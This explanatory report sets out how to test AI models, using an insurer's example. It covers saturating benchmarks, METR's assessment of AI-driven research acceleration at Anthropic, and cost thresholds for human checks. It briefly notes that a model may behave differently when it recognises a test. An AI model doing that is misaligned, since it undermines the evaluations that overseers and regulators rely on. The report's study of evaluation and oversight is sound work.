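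A second model that checks the first may share its weaknesses. If two models each fail on 3% of files independently, both will fail on only 0.09%. If they fail on the same files, both will fail on 3%, and the check will catch none of the first model's failures. Kelly and colleagues found strong overlap in some families. In one, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed tries. A company that uses one model to check another should measure how often both are wrong about the same file rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

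Even 300 independent trials support a conclusion only about files like those in the test. A new claim form or a different phone camera can cause failures that didn't occur with the old files. Also, if customers learn that a certain description gets claims paid, more of them will use it.

To catch these changes, the insurer has to keep checking a random sample of the letters it sends. A clerk who checks ten a week needs about seven months to reach 300, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

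## Showing that a model cannot do something

The insurer also relies on AI being *unable* to do certain things. Suppose it no longer accepts photographs as proof of damage and instead holds a live video call, in which a clerk tells the customer where to point the phone. The call is good evidence only as long as nobody can fake it with AI. To test whether anyone can, the company has some of its staff try to fake 300 calls, and the clerks catch every one.

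If a single fake had fooled a clerk under normal working conditions, the company would know that faking a call is possible. A success like that gives a *lower bound*, which is evidence that a system can do at least this much. The 300 failures give only a weak *upper bound*, which is evidence that it can do no more than this. By the 3/n rule, they put the success rate below 1%, but a gang that succeeds 1% of the time still has an 87% chance of getting at least one fake through in 200 attempts. The 1% limit also applies only to the tools, instructions and skill that the staff used. A better harness can change the result completely, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

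### Who depends on an upper bound

An employer that wants a model to write letters needs a lower bound on the model's ability. If its testers make little effort to get good work out of the model, the employer misses out on some useful help. The same lack of effort is more dangerous when someone needs an upper bound, because it makes a risky system look safe. Everyday lists of what models can't do are also unreliable when testers make little effort, although people's safety seldom depends on them.

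Developers and regulators have the greatest need for upper bounds. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to hold back a model or add protections if evaluations found particularly worrying abilities. A decision to release a model then rests partly on evidence that it lacks those abilities. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Pillay that this gives developers an incentive to find fewer problems. He thought outside testing should be compulsory.

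### Why the useful tests are running out

A benchmark can provide an upper bound on a model's ability if it is easier than the task people are worried about. If a model can't fix a bug that takes an engineer an hour, it very probably can't do a year of an AI researcher's work. Once it can fix the bug, the benchmark no longer provides that reassurance, even though nobody has shown that the model can do the researcher's job.

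In early 2026 a METR staff member, writing personally, argued that benchmarks of this kind are running out. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper bounds on what the models can do.
2. A benchmark provides an upper bound only while the best models still fail a good part of it.
3. Models are getting through benchmarks faster and faster. GPQA was extremely hard for them in early 2024 and saturated about a year later. By early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but a dozen or so of METR's time-horizon tasks.
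4. Harder benchmarks cost more and take longer to make, so models may saturate them before they are finished.
5. If progress continues at the current rate, then by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

The fourth step can be expensive. GPQA cost about $100,000 to create, which shocked many academics at the time. To time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would need 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialists' work. That would easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

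A million dollars isn't much for a company that spends billions on computing, so the time matters more than the money. A new test can quickly become too easy. In November, METR's best estimate for public models was up to 27 hours on its new tasks. If the tasks are comparable, those models would already have succeeded at nearly half of a set of 32-hour tasks commissioned in early 2026. To stay ahead of the models, the tasks would have to double in length every 3.6 months, and the cost of timing people on them would grow about tenfold in a year.

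The prediction in the fifth step isn't due yet. For tasks with checkable answers it looks on course, since at the same pace 27 hours would grow to about 100 hours by mid-2027. It is less convincing as a claim about every benchmark, because models still fail at some work that needs judgment, such as designing useful evaluations. But experts have to grade such work by hand each time a new model comes out.

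Tests of hacking skill became too easy for models sooner. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the older tests set narrow puzzles, such as a scripted challenge or a search for old bugs left out of the model's training data. By July 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outgrown them. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's AI agents beat every public test within four weeks. Regulators can no longer use these puzzles to argue that a model couldn't break into a well-defended network, though a perfect score doesn't prove that it could.

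### A survey in place of a test

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its safety policy, a model would reach the ASL-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

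METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that a survey of 16 people provided little evidence about the risk. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked unanimous and reassuring even if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%.

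Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. Still, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can correct overestimates of the model while leaving underestimates in place.

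The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey described itself as one of the main inputs for "ruling out" ASL-4, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Such use can be good evidence, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release a model.

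### Other ways to establish a limit

If benchmarks no longer provide upper bounds, developers and regulators have four main alternatives.

| Method | What it can establish | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled study | How much a model helps certain people with a task | Months | The model may be out of date by the end |
| Expert forecast | How likely experts think a capability is | Fast | Experts may lack inside information |
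| Staff survey | What people who use the model every day believe | Fast | Staff may misjudge the model or favour their employer |
| Outside assessment | What independent experts conclude from internal data | Eleven weeks at Anthropic | The public may not see the evidence |

In a controlled study, researchers randomly decide who may use the model, or on which tasks, and compare the results. This comes closer to the real concern than a benchmark does, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. But a finding of "no significant effect" can be consistent with a large effect. Suppose a study finds that people work 5% faster with a model, with a confidence interval from 15% slower to 25% faster. That is evidence against a gain above 25%, but a gain of 20% is still quite possible. The participants may also be less skilled with the model than the people a regulator worries about.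 METR's 2025 study found no significant gain in developers' productivity, and its method later became less reliable.

Forecasts are quicker, but experts have often underestimated progress. When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the available models scored only 2%. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2%, which Pillay reported Epoch AI's director as calling "far better than our team expected so soon after release". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more recent example. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace. A forecast is probably more useful for deciding when to test again than for showing that a capability is absent.

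Staff surveys can cover models the public hasn't seen, but the answers may not measure what the evaluator needs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Even if they were right, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

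### What METR found at Anthropic

The fourth method had a major trial in 2026, when a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

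The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that under Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy, a model's effect on research crosses a threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. To show that it was below the threshold, Anthropic therefore needed an upper bound of less than two on this speedup.

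| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

These estimates don't rule out a doubling. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain.

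In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, in the report's private version the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a speedup above two plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. A reader of the public version would reasonably have assumed that the speedup was further below two.

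METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

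### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence.

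METR's access had limits too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it could not test for itself whether better elicitation would change the results.

Anthropic said that the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it argues that evaluators with deep access can share reasoned conclusions when the company can't publish everything itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to form their own views from published evidence. Otherwise they can't easily tell a thorough evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

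Cotra's argument is especially strong for claims that something doesn't exist. Anyone can check a successful attack or a correct proof without knowing how many attempts came before it. But to judge METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, a reader needs to know where METR looked, and Anthropic redacted that analysis. Showing the full report to a second evaluator or a regulator would help without revealing it to competitors.

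The assessment was also slow compared with how fast models improve. In the eleven weeks it took, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by about 60%.

### What a claim of absence should contain

A useful claim first describes the elicitation. For its video calls, the insurer should record the staff's tools, skill, time, budget and number of attempts. It could hire someone with experience in video effects and pay the testers a bonus for every fake that gets past a clerk.

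The claim also needs a safety margin, because the model's real limit may be higher than the measured one. Suppose a dangerous job takes a skilled person 400 hours, and a model has a 50% time horizon of 17 hours. On the curve used earlier to explain time horizons, with α = 6 and β = 0.6, the model would succeed one time in ten at tasks of about 216 hours. If one success in ten is enough to do harm, the model could do the 400-hour job often enough after less than one more doubling of its time horizon, even though 17 hours is far below 400. Nobody has tested the curve that far out, which is another reason for a wide margin.

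The same calculation helps set an expiry date for the claim that the model can't do the job. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by the required factor of 400/216, or about 1.85, in a little over three months. The claim should expire well before then, and sooner still if a better model or harness comes out. The insurer can't calculate a date for fake video calls as precisely, but it could repeat its test every three months and after any major release of a video model.

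Finally, a claim that a model can't do something should state what happens if it is wrong. The insurer might accept video evidence only for insurance claims up to $10,000 and send an inspector to one in twenty homes, chosen at random. If someone learned to fake the calls, an average of 19 false claims would get through before an inspector found one, at a cost of up to $190,000. If the company can't afford that loss, it should inspect more homes now, even if its staff have never managed to fake a call.

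## Uneven ability and tests drawn from an organisation's own work

A manager at the insurer starts a new clerk on simple claims and then moves her to harder ones. Once she can handle a disputed exclusion, nobody goes back to check whether she can add up an invoice. That check is still worth making with an AI model, because the model may write a sound letter about the exclusion and get the invoice wrong.

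A model's ability varies widely across tasks that people find equally hard, which researchers call *jaggedness*. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are uneven too, so it measures a model against the human pattern. A model would count as smooth if it were better than people by the same margin at everything, or worse by the same margin at everything.

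### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

People find a task hard when it takes long training, a good memory or steady attention. A model has been trained on more case law than any lawyer has read, so it may easily answer a question that would take a clerk an afternoon of research. It may also miscount the cracked tiles in a photograph, which the clerk could count at a glance.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review) that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. Exams for people depend on that link. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly read a contract, but a model might pass by memorising thousands of books, which no person does.

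Mitchell also describes an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Several models did much worse when the problems included such details, which are very common in claim files.

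Mitchell goes too far when she says that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. Most of her examples involve older models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index works as well as it does because a model that is better at one test is usually better at others. But the index compares models overall, so a manager can't use it to predict which of two files that look equally easy the model will get wrong.

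Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task they compute how far the model is from the human average, in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Each z-score is capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. The example uses two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles.

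| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged. These numbers depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from experts, so against ordinary adults both models would look much better at mathematics and therefore more jagged. The cap can also hide unevenness. If a later model were 8 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 3 above them in the puzzles, both scores would be 3 and the index would be zero.

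The paper also distinguishes between the jaggedness that benchmarks show and the jaggedness that users perceive, and this distinction is more useful to an employer. The two may differ because users write poor prompts or because the benchmark doesn't resemble their work. An experiment with management consultants shows what can happen when users misjudge a model's weaknesses.

### The consultant experiment

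In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, and Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises it. After measuring the consultants' starting performance, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

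One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which required ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants whose initial performance was in the lower half improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

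The researchers chose the other assignment to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. It was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and prompt overview | 60.0% |

The two AI groups averaged about 65%, 19 percentage points below the consultants who worked alone. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed a critical point in the interviews, and many consultants trusted its analysis. The group with the prompt overview did worst. The overview may have made them more confident in the tool, but the result doesn't establish the reason.

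The boundary found in 2023 is now out of date. A model from late 2026 may well find the clue in the interview notes, and GPT-4's failure on one case is no reason for a company to keep brand strategy away from AI. The 19-point drop is also not the average effect of using AI, since it comes from a single case that the researchers picked to be difficult for the model.

Experienced people doing work much like their daily jobs couldn't tell which tasks were beyond GPT-4, and this is the finding more likely to last. GPT-4's wrong analysis was as fluent as its good work. Better models will make such failures rarer, but people who see fewer errors may also check less carefully.

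If a company plans to have a person review the model's work, it has to test the person and the model together. A clerk who starts from a plausible but wrong draft may do worse than one who starts from a blank page.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published some of the best data on how models do at a company's real work. Its researchers give tasks to coding agents all day, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help.

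| Tasks, by the time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

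Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so these tasks are not a random sample. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes the company's method at that time. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, an estimate of human working time served as the measure of difficulty, and the analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

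An agent's success rate depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If agents eventually succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have succeeded without help at fewer than 30%, and a manager could truthfully report either number.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise since March. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates above. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the model. OpenAI also said in September that researchers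 were handing over longer and higher-level work, which could have hidden some of the model's improvement. An organisation can separate the two effects by calculating the success rate for each type of task in both months and weighting the rates by the same mix.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude "led" work if it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks. A company that delegated only the easiest tenth of its tasks could have a success rate of 100% and a share of 10%.

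### How far real work lags behind benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to challenge the best-known charts of AI progress. He compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that, for the same models, benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models of 1 September, he puts the benchmark-based horizon at 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's horizon is about 12 minutes.

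Naam reconstructed the figure of 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than taking it from a METR measurement. The similar figure of 27 hours from Kinniment and colleagues is a 50% horizon. It would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours on the curve used earlier to explain time horizons, with β = 0.6. Since 5.4 hours is 27 times 12 minutes, the ratio of 133 looks much too high, and 33 is more plausible.

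OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check of the other side of the comparison. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the bands, and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates, gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also fits his claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown slowly. But at 50% success, METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and OpenAI's horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's.

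The 50% figures are more reliable, because 2.2 hours lies inside the range of the data. The 80% figures require extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to 15 minutes. Success on the longest tasks nearly tripled, which flattened the curve and kept the 80% horizon low. METR has pointed out this fault in the two-parameter curve. Measured success rates on tasks of 10 to 20 minutes would show whether the agents improved as little there as the 80% figures suggest.

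A twelvefold gap is still large, but some of it comes from counting hours differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, estimates how long a task takes someone who knows the field but not the context of that task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If an outsider needs three times as long as an insider, METR's 27 hours are 9 insider hours, and the gap shrinks to about fourfold.

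METR and OpenAI also measure success differently. A program checks the solutions to METR's tasks, whereas an OpenAI researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded alone. Some real tasks may also be impossible. Naam lists this objection among his critics' replies. If 15% of delegated tasks can't succeed, an agent needs to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Most METR tasks have been completed by at least one person, but OpenAI's figures have no such human baseline.

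Selective delegation could make the true gap larger. If researchers keep the work they expect agents to fail at, the success rate across all their tasks of that length is below 46%. Epoch AI gives reasons to expect this, since METR's benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear measure of success.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. This agrees with Naam's general view, but the pace of a whole research programme depends on much more than the length of task an agent can finish.

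Naam is therefore probably right that horizons are much shorter in real work, but his largest ratios aren't reliable. The charts are right about the tasks they cover, but their hours shouldn't be read as hours of a particular company's work. The insurer can't convert METR's figure to its own work by dividing by 12 or 33, because the right ratio depends on the insurer's tasks, staff and definition of success.

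### Choosing the cases

The insurer's own records are the best source of test cases. The insurer should draw cases at random from all the claims it has handled, including those nobody would have thought to give a model. If clerks pick the cases, they will pick ones that seem difficult to them, and the test will miss simple invoices that the model misreads.

A purely random sample has a different problem, because it contains very few of the rare claims on which a mistake is expensive. The company can solve this by dividing claims by type and by the cost of an error, sampling each group separately, and then weighting the results by each group's share of the real workload. Suppose it tests 300 files:

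| Group | Share of claims | Right | Cost of an error | Cost of errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, small sum | 80% | 98 of 100 | $50 | $800 |
| Routine, large sum | 12% | 95 of 100 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Awkward, small sum | 6% | 40 of 50 | $100 | $1,200 |
| Awkward, large sum | 2% | 30 of 50 | $5,000 | $40,000 |

The model got 88% of the test files right, but it would get about 96% right on the company's actual mix of claims. Neither figure reflects that awkward claims for large sums, which make up one claim in fifty, account for about three quarters of the expected cost of errors. If clerks keep handling those claims, the cost of the model's errors falls from $54,000 to $14,000 per 1,000 claims. The groups of test files are large enough to show which kinds of claim cause problems, but too small to certify that the model meets a 97% standard on any one kind.

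The awkward claims should include some with missing pages, contradictory dates, bad photographs or irrelevant details, and some where the right action is to refer the claim to a colleague. The company can also add variants of some routine files, similar to the variants in *Humanity's First Exam*, to check for the brittleness Mitchell describes.

Each file should contain only what a clerk had on the day of the decision. An old file may also hold a later letter that reveals the outcome, and a model that finds it will score well for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers beside malignant ones.

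The past decision may be wrong too, so two experienced clerks should decide each case independently, without seeing that decision, and a third should settle any disagreements. If the third can't, the case has no reliable answer and belongs in a pilot.

The company should keep the files private and divide them into two sets. The people who write the prompts and build the harness may use one set as often as they like, but they should never see the other, which the company saves for the final test. If they see it, they will gradually adjust the prompts to suit those particular files, and the score will rise more than the quality of the work.

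### Scoring the model against staff

A model's score of 95% is hard to interpret until the company knows how its clerks would do on the same files. The clerks should work from the same documents as the model, within their normal time limits. Someone then puts all the letters into one template, removes names and other signs of who wrote them, and shuffles them. Otherwise, a grader who distrusts AI may find faults in the model's letters that she would overlook in a colleague's. The graders use criteria written before anyone saw the results.

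The consultant experiment is a reason to add a third condition, in which clerks work with the model's draft. These should be different clerks, because someone who has already decided a case will remember it. Suppose clerks alone get 96% right, the model alone gets 90%, and clerks with drafts get 92%. The clerks' review would then remove only about a fifth of the model's errors, and the company would send out twice as many wrong letters as it does with clerks alone. It might still accept this for small claims if the drafts save enough time, but it shouldn't describe the review as a safeguard.

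The company can also test whether its clerks can tell where the model is weak. Before seeing any results, the clerks mark the files on which they would trust it. If the model gets 94% of the trusted files right and 93% of the others, the clerks' judgment is no basis for deciding which letters to check, and the measured groups in the table would be a better guide.

### Work without an answer key

Some decisions, such as whether to believe a customer's story about a slow leak, can't go into such a test because nobody knows the right answer. For these, the insurer can run a supervised pilot on new claims. Clerks make every decision, but they see the model's assessment for only a randomly chosen half of the claims. They write down a provisional view before opening the assessment, so that a fluent answer sways them less.

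The insurer then compares how long the claims took, how many customers appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how much it paid out. No one measure is enough. If appeals fall, for example, the decisions may have improved, or the insurer may be paying more doubtful claims. The insurer can also put known errors into a few assessments and count how many the clerks catch before a decision goes out.

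The pilot needs a clear rule about what the system may do by itself. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The insurer could similarly let the system gather documents and calculate sums but require a clerk's approval for any payment or refusal.

Some mistakes take time to find. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Further corrections followed later that month. Many experts were examining those results, whereas an unfair refusal may go unnoticed until the customer consults a lawyer.

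The insurer should therefore report unresolved cases instead of leaving them out. Suppose that after six months 60 of 100 pilot decisions have held up, 15 have proved wrong and 25 are still in dispute. Leaving out the disputed decisions gives a success rate of 80%, but the final figure could be from 60% to 85%.

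## A procedure for judging each new model by the same criteria

The insurer also hires builders to repair its customers' homes, and someone has to review each builder's contract before the company signs it. A review is right if it finds every clause that departs from the company's standard terms. Suppose the company is considering a model for this work and expects a new release every few months. It can settle once what it needs from a reviewer, and after that only repeat the measurements:

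1. Name the decision. Here a person can review the contract, a model can review it with a person checking the result, or a model can review it alone.
2. Describe what the task demands, such as how long the contracts are, how much law they involve and how often pages are missing.
3. Put a price on an error and on a check.
4. Work out the success rate that each option needs.
5. Test the model on the company's own contracts.
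6. Record the result with the model version, the harness, the date and an expiry date.
7. Retest when the result expires, or earlier if one of a list of events occurs.

The company should finish the first four steps before it tests anything. Otherwise someone who likes a particular model may set the required success rate just below that model's score.

### From costs to success rates

Suppose a person charges $40 for a review and is right 97% of the time. A model charges $1. An error that nobody catches costs the company $500 on average. A check costs $10 and catches 80% of the model's errors, which the checker then repairs at no extra cost. If the model fails on a share q of the contracts, the average cost of one review is

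person: 40 + 0.03 × 500 = 55

model with a check: 1 + 10 + 0.2 × 500q = 11 + 100q

model alone: 1 + 500q

The checked model is cheaper than the person when q is below 44%, so it needs a success rate above 56%. The model alone is cheapest when q is below 2.5%, a success rate above 97.5%. The second threshold comes from a simple rule, which is to drop the check when

q < cost of a check / (share of errors caught × cost of an error)

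Here that is 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5%. Below this failure rate, the check costs more than the errors it prevents.

Now suppose three models come out in one year, and the company somehow knows their true success rates.

| Release | Success rate | Person | Model with check | Model alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | $55 | $61 | $251 | Person |
| June | 91% | $55 | $20 | $46 | Model with check |
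| November | 98.5% | $55 | $12.50 | $8.50 | Model alone |

The decision changes twice under the same criteria. The June model makes three times as many errors as the person, but after the check only 1.8% of its contracts still contain an error, compared with 3% of the person's.

A model that just meets the 56% threshold would leave errors in 8.8% of contracts even after the check, nearly three times the person's rate. The company would accept this only because the reviews are cheap. If it wants no more errors than it has now, it needs a model with a success rate of 85%. If errors also damage its reputation, it should include that damage in the cost of an error.

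### When an error costs more

A higher price for errors raises both thresholds, but the one for working alone soon becomes very hard to meet.

| Cost of an error | Checked model beats person above | Model alone is cheapest above | Error-free cases needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Any success rate | 87.5% | 24 |
| $500 | 56% | 97.5% | 120 |
| $5,000 | 82% | 99.75% | 1,200 |

As errors become more expensive, the threshold for the model alone approaches 100%, but the threshold for the checked model never rises above 85%, because at 85% the checked model lets through as few errors as the person does.

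Companies rarely know exactly what an error costs, but they can find out whether the exact figure matters. For the June model, a check is the cheapest option if an error costs more than $139, so a rough guess is enough. The November model should work alone only if an error costs less than $833. If the insurer thinks the cost is between $300 and $1,500, it should keep the check. As with its claims, it should treat very large contracts as a separate group with their own error cost.

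### How much testing each decision needs

The company needs little evidence to use a model whose work is checked. If a model gets at least 16 of 20 contracts right, the company can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is above 56%. The June model has a 97% chance of passing this test, and the January model has less than a 1% chance.

Letting the model work alone requires much more testing. By the 3/n rule, the company needs about 120 contracts without an error to support a success rate of at least 97.5%. The November model is good enough, but it has only a 16% chance of getting through 120 contracts without an error. A test that used about 1,300 contracts and allowed a suitable number of errors would give it roughly an 80% chance of passing.

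That larger test is probably not worth the cost. Having two people work out the right answer for each contract, at $40 per person, would cost $104,000 for 1,300 contracts. Dropping the check saves $4 per contract, so the test would pay for itself only after 26,000 contracts. The 20-contract test costs $1,600 and can save $35 per contract, so it can pay for itself after 46. An insurer with a few thousand contracts a year should therefore start using a checked model quickly but not rush to drop the check. Meanwhile, each checked contract adds evidence about the model, as long as the company allows for the errors that checkers miss.

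Testing many releases also raises the chance that one passes by luck. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of doing so. If the company tests ten such models on fresh contracts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The company can instead require about 185 error-free contracts, which lowers each model's chance to 1%, or it can retest any model that passes before dropping the check.

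The test must also be fair to each new model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt written for the old model may work poorly with the new one. The insurer could allow two days of prompt-writing per release, so that no model gets more help than another.

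As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five cases for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning the prompt and 20–30% for the final test. If the insurer's 120 test contracts had to be a quarter of the total, it would need 480 contracts. But the guide adds that the number of tuning cases matters more than the percentage, so 40 for tuning and 120 for the test may be enough.

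### What to record and when it expires

*Version Drift* recommends recording the model, the harness, the date, the scoring method, and whether the model's name refers to a fixed version or to whatever the provider currently offers. It also recommends keeping the raw answers where privacy rules allow. These help because an average score can't show whether an update caused a few more errors everywhere or many more in one kind of contract.

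The insurer's record for the June model might read: *Standard repair contracts under $50,000. Model M, fixed version of 3 June 2026, harness 2.1, one attempt, $1. On 10 June, 109 of 120 right. Use with a check. Expires 10 December 2026, or earlier if a retest event occurs.*

A decision against using a model should expire sooner than a decision to use one with a check. After January's test, the company keeps using people, and it can't tell from their work that a much better model has arrived. Missing such a release could cost it up to $54 per contract. Once the company uses the June model with a check, missing a release can cost at most $19 per contract, and the checkers will notice if the work gets worse.

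### Events that should lead to a retest

| Event | How the insurer finds out | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | The provider announces it | Run the 20-contract test |
| A silent update | Results change on a fixed set of contracts | Repeat the set, then run the full test |
| A changed harness | The company's own log of changes | Run the full test |
| A changed price | The invoice | Recalculate the thresholds |
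| Changed inputs | A new contract template or type of builder | Test on new contracts of that kind |
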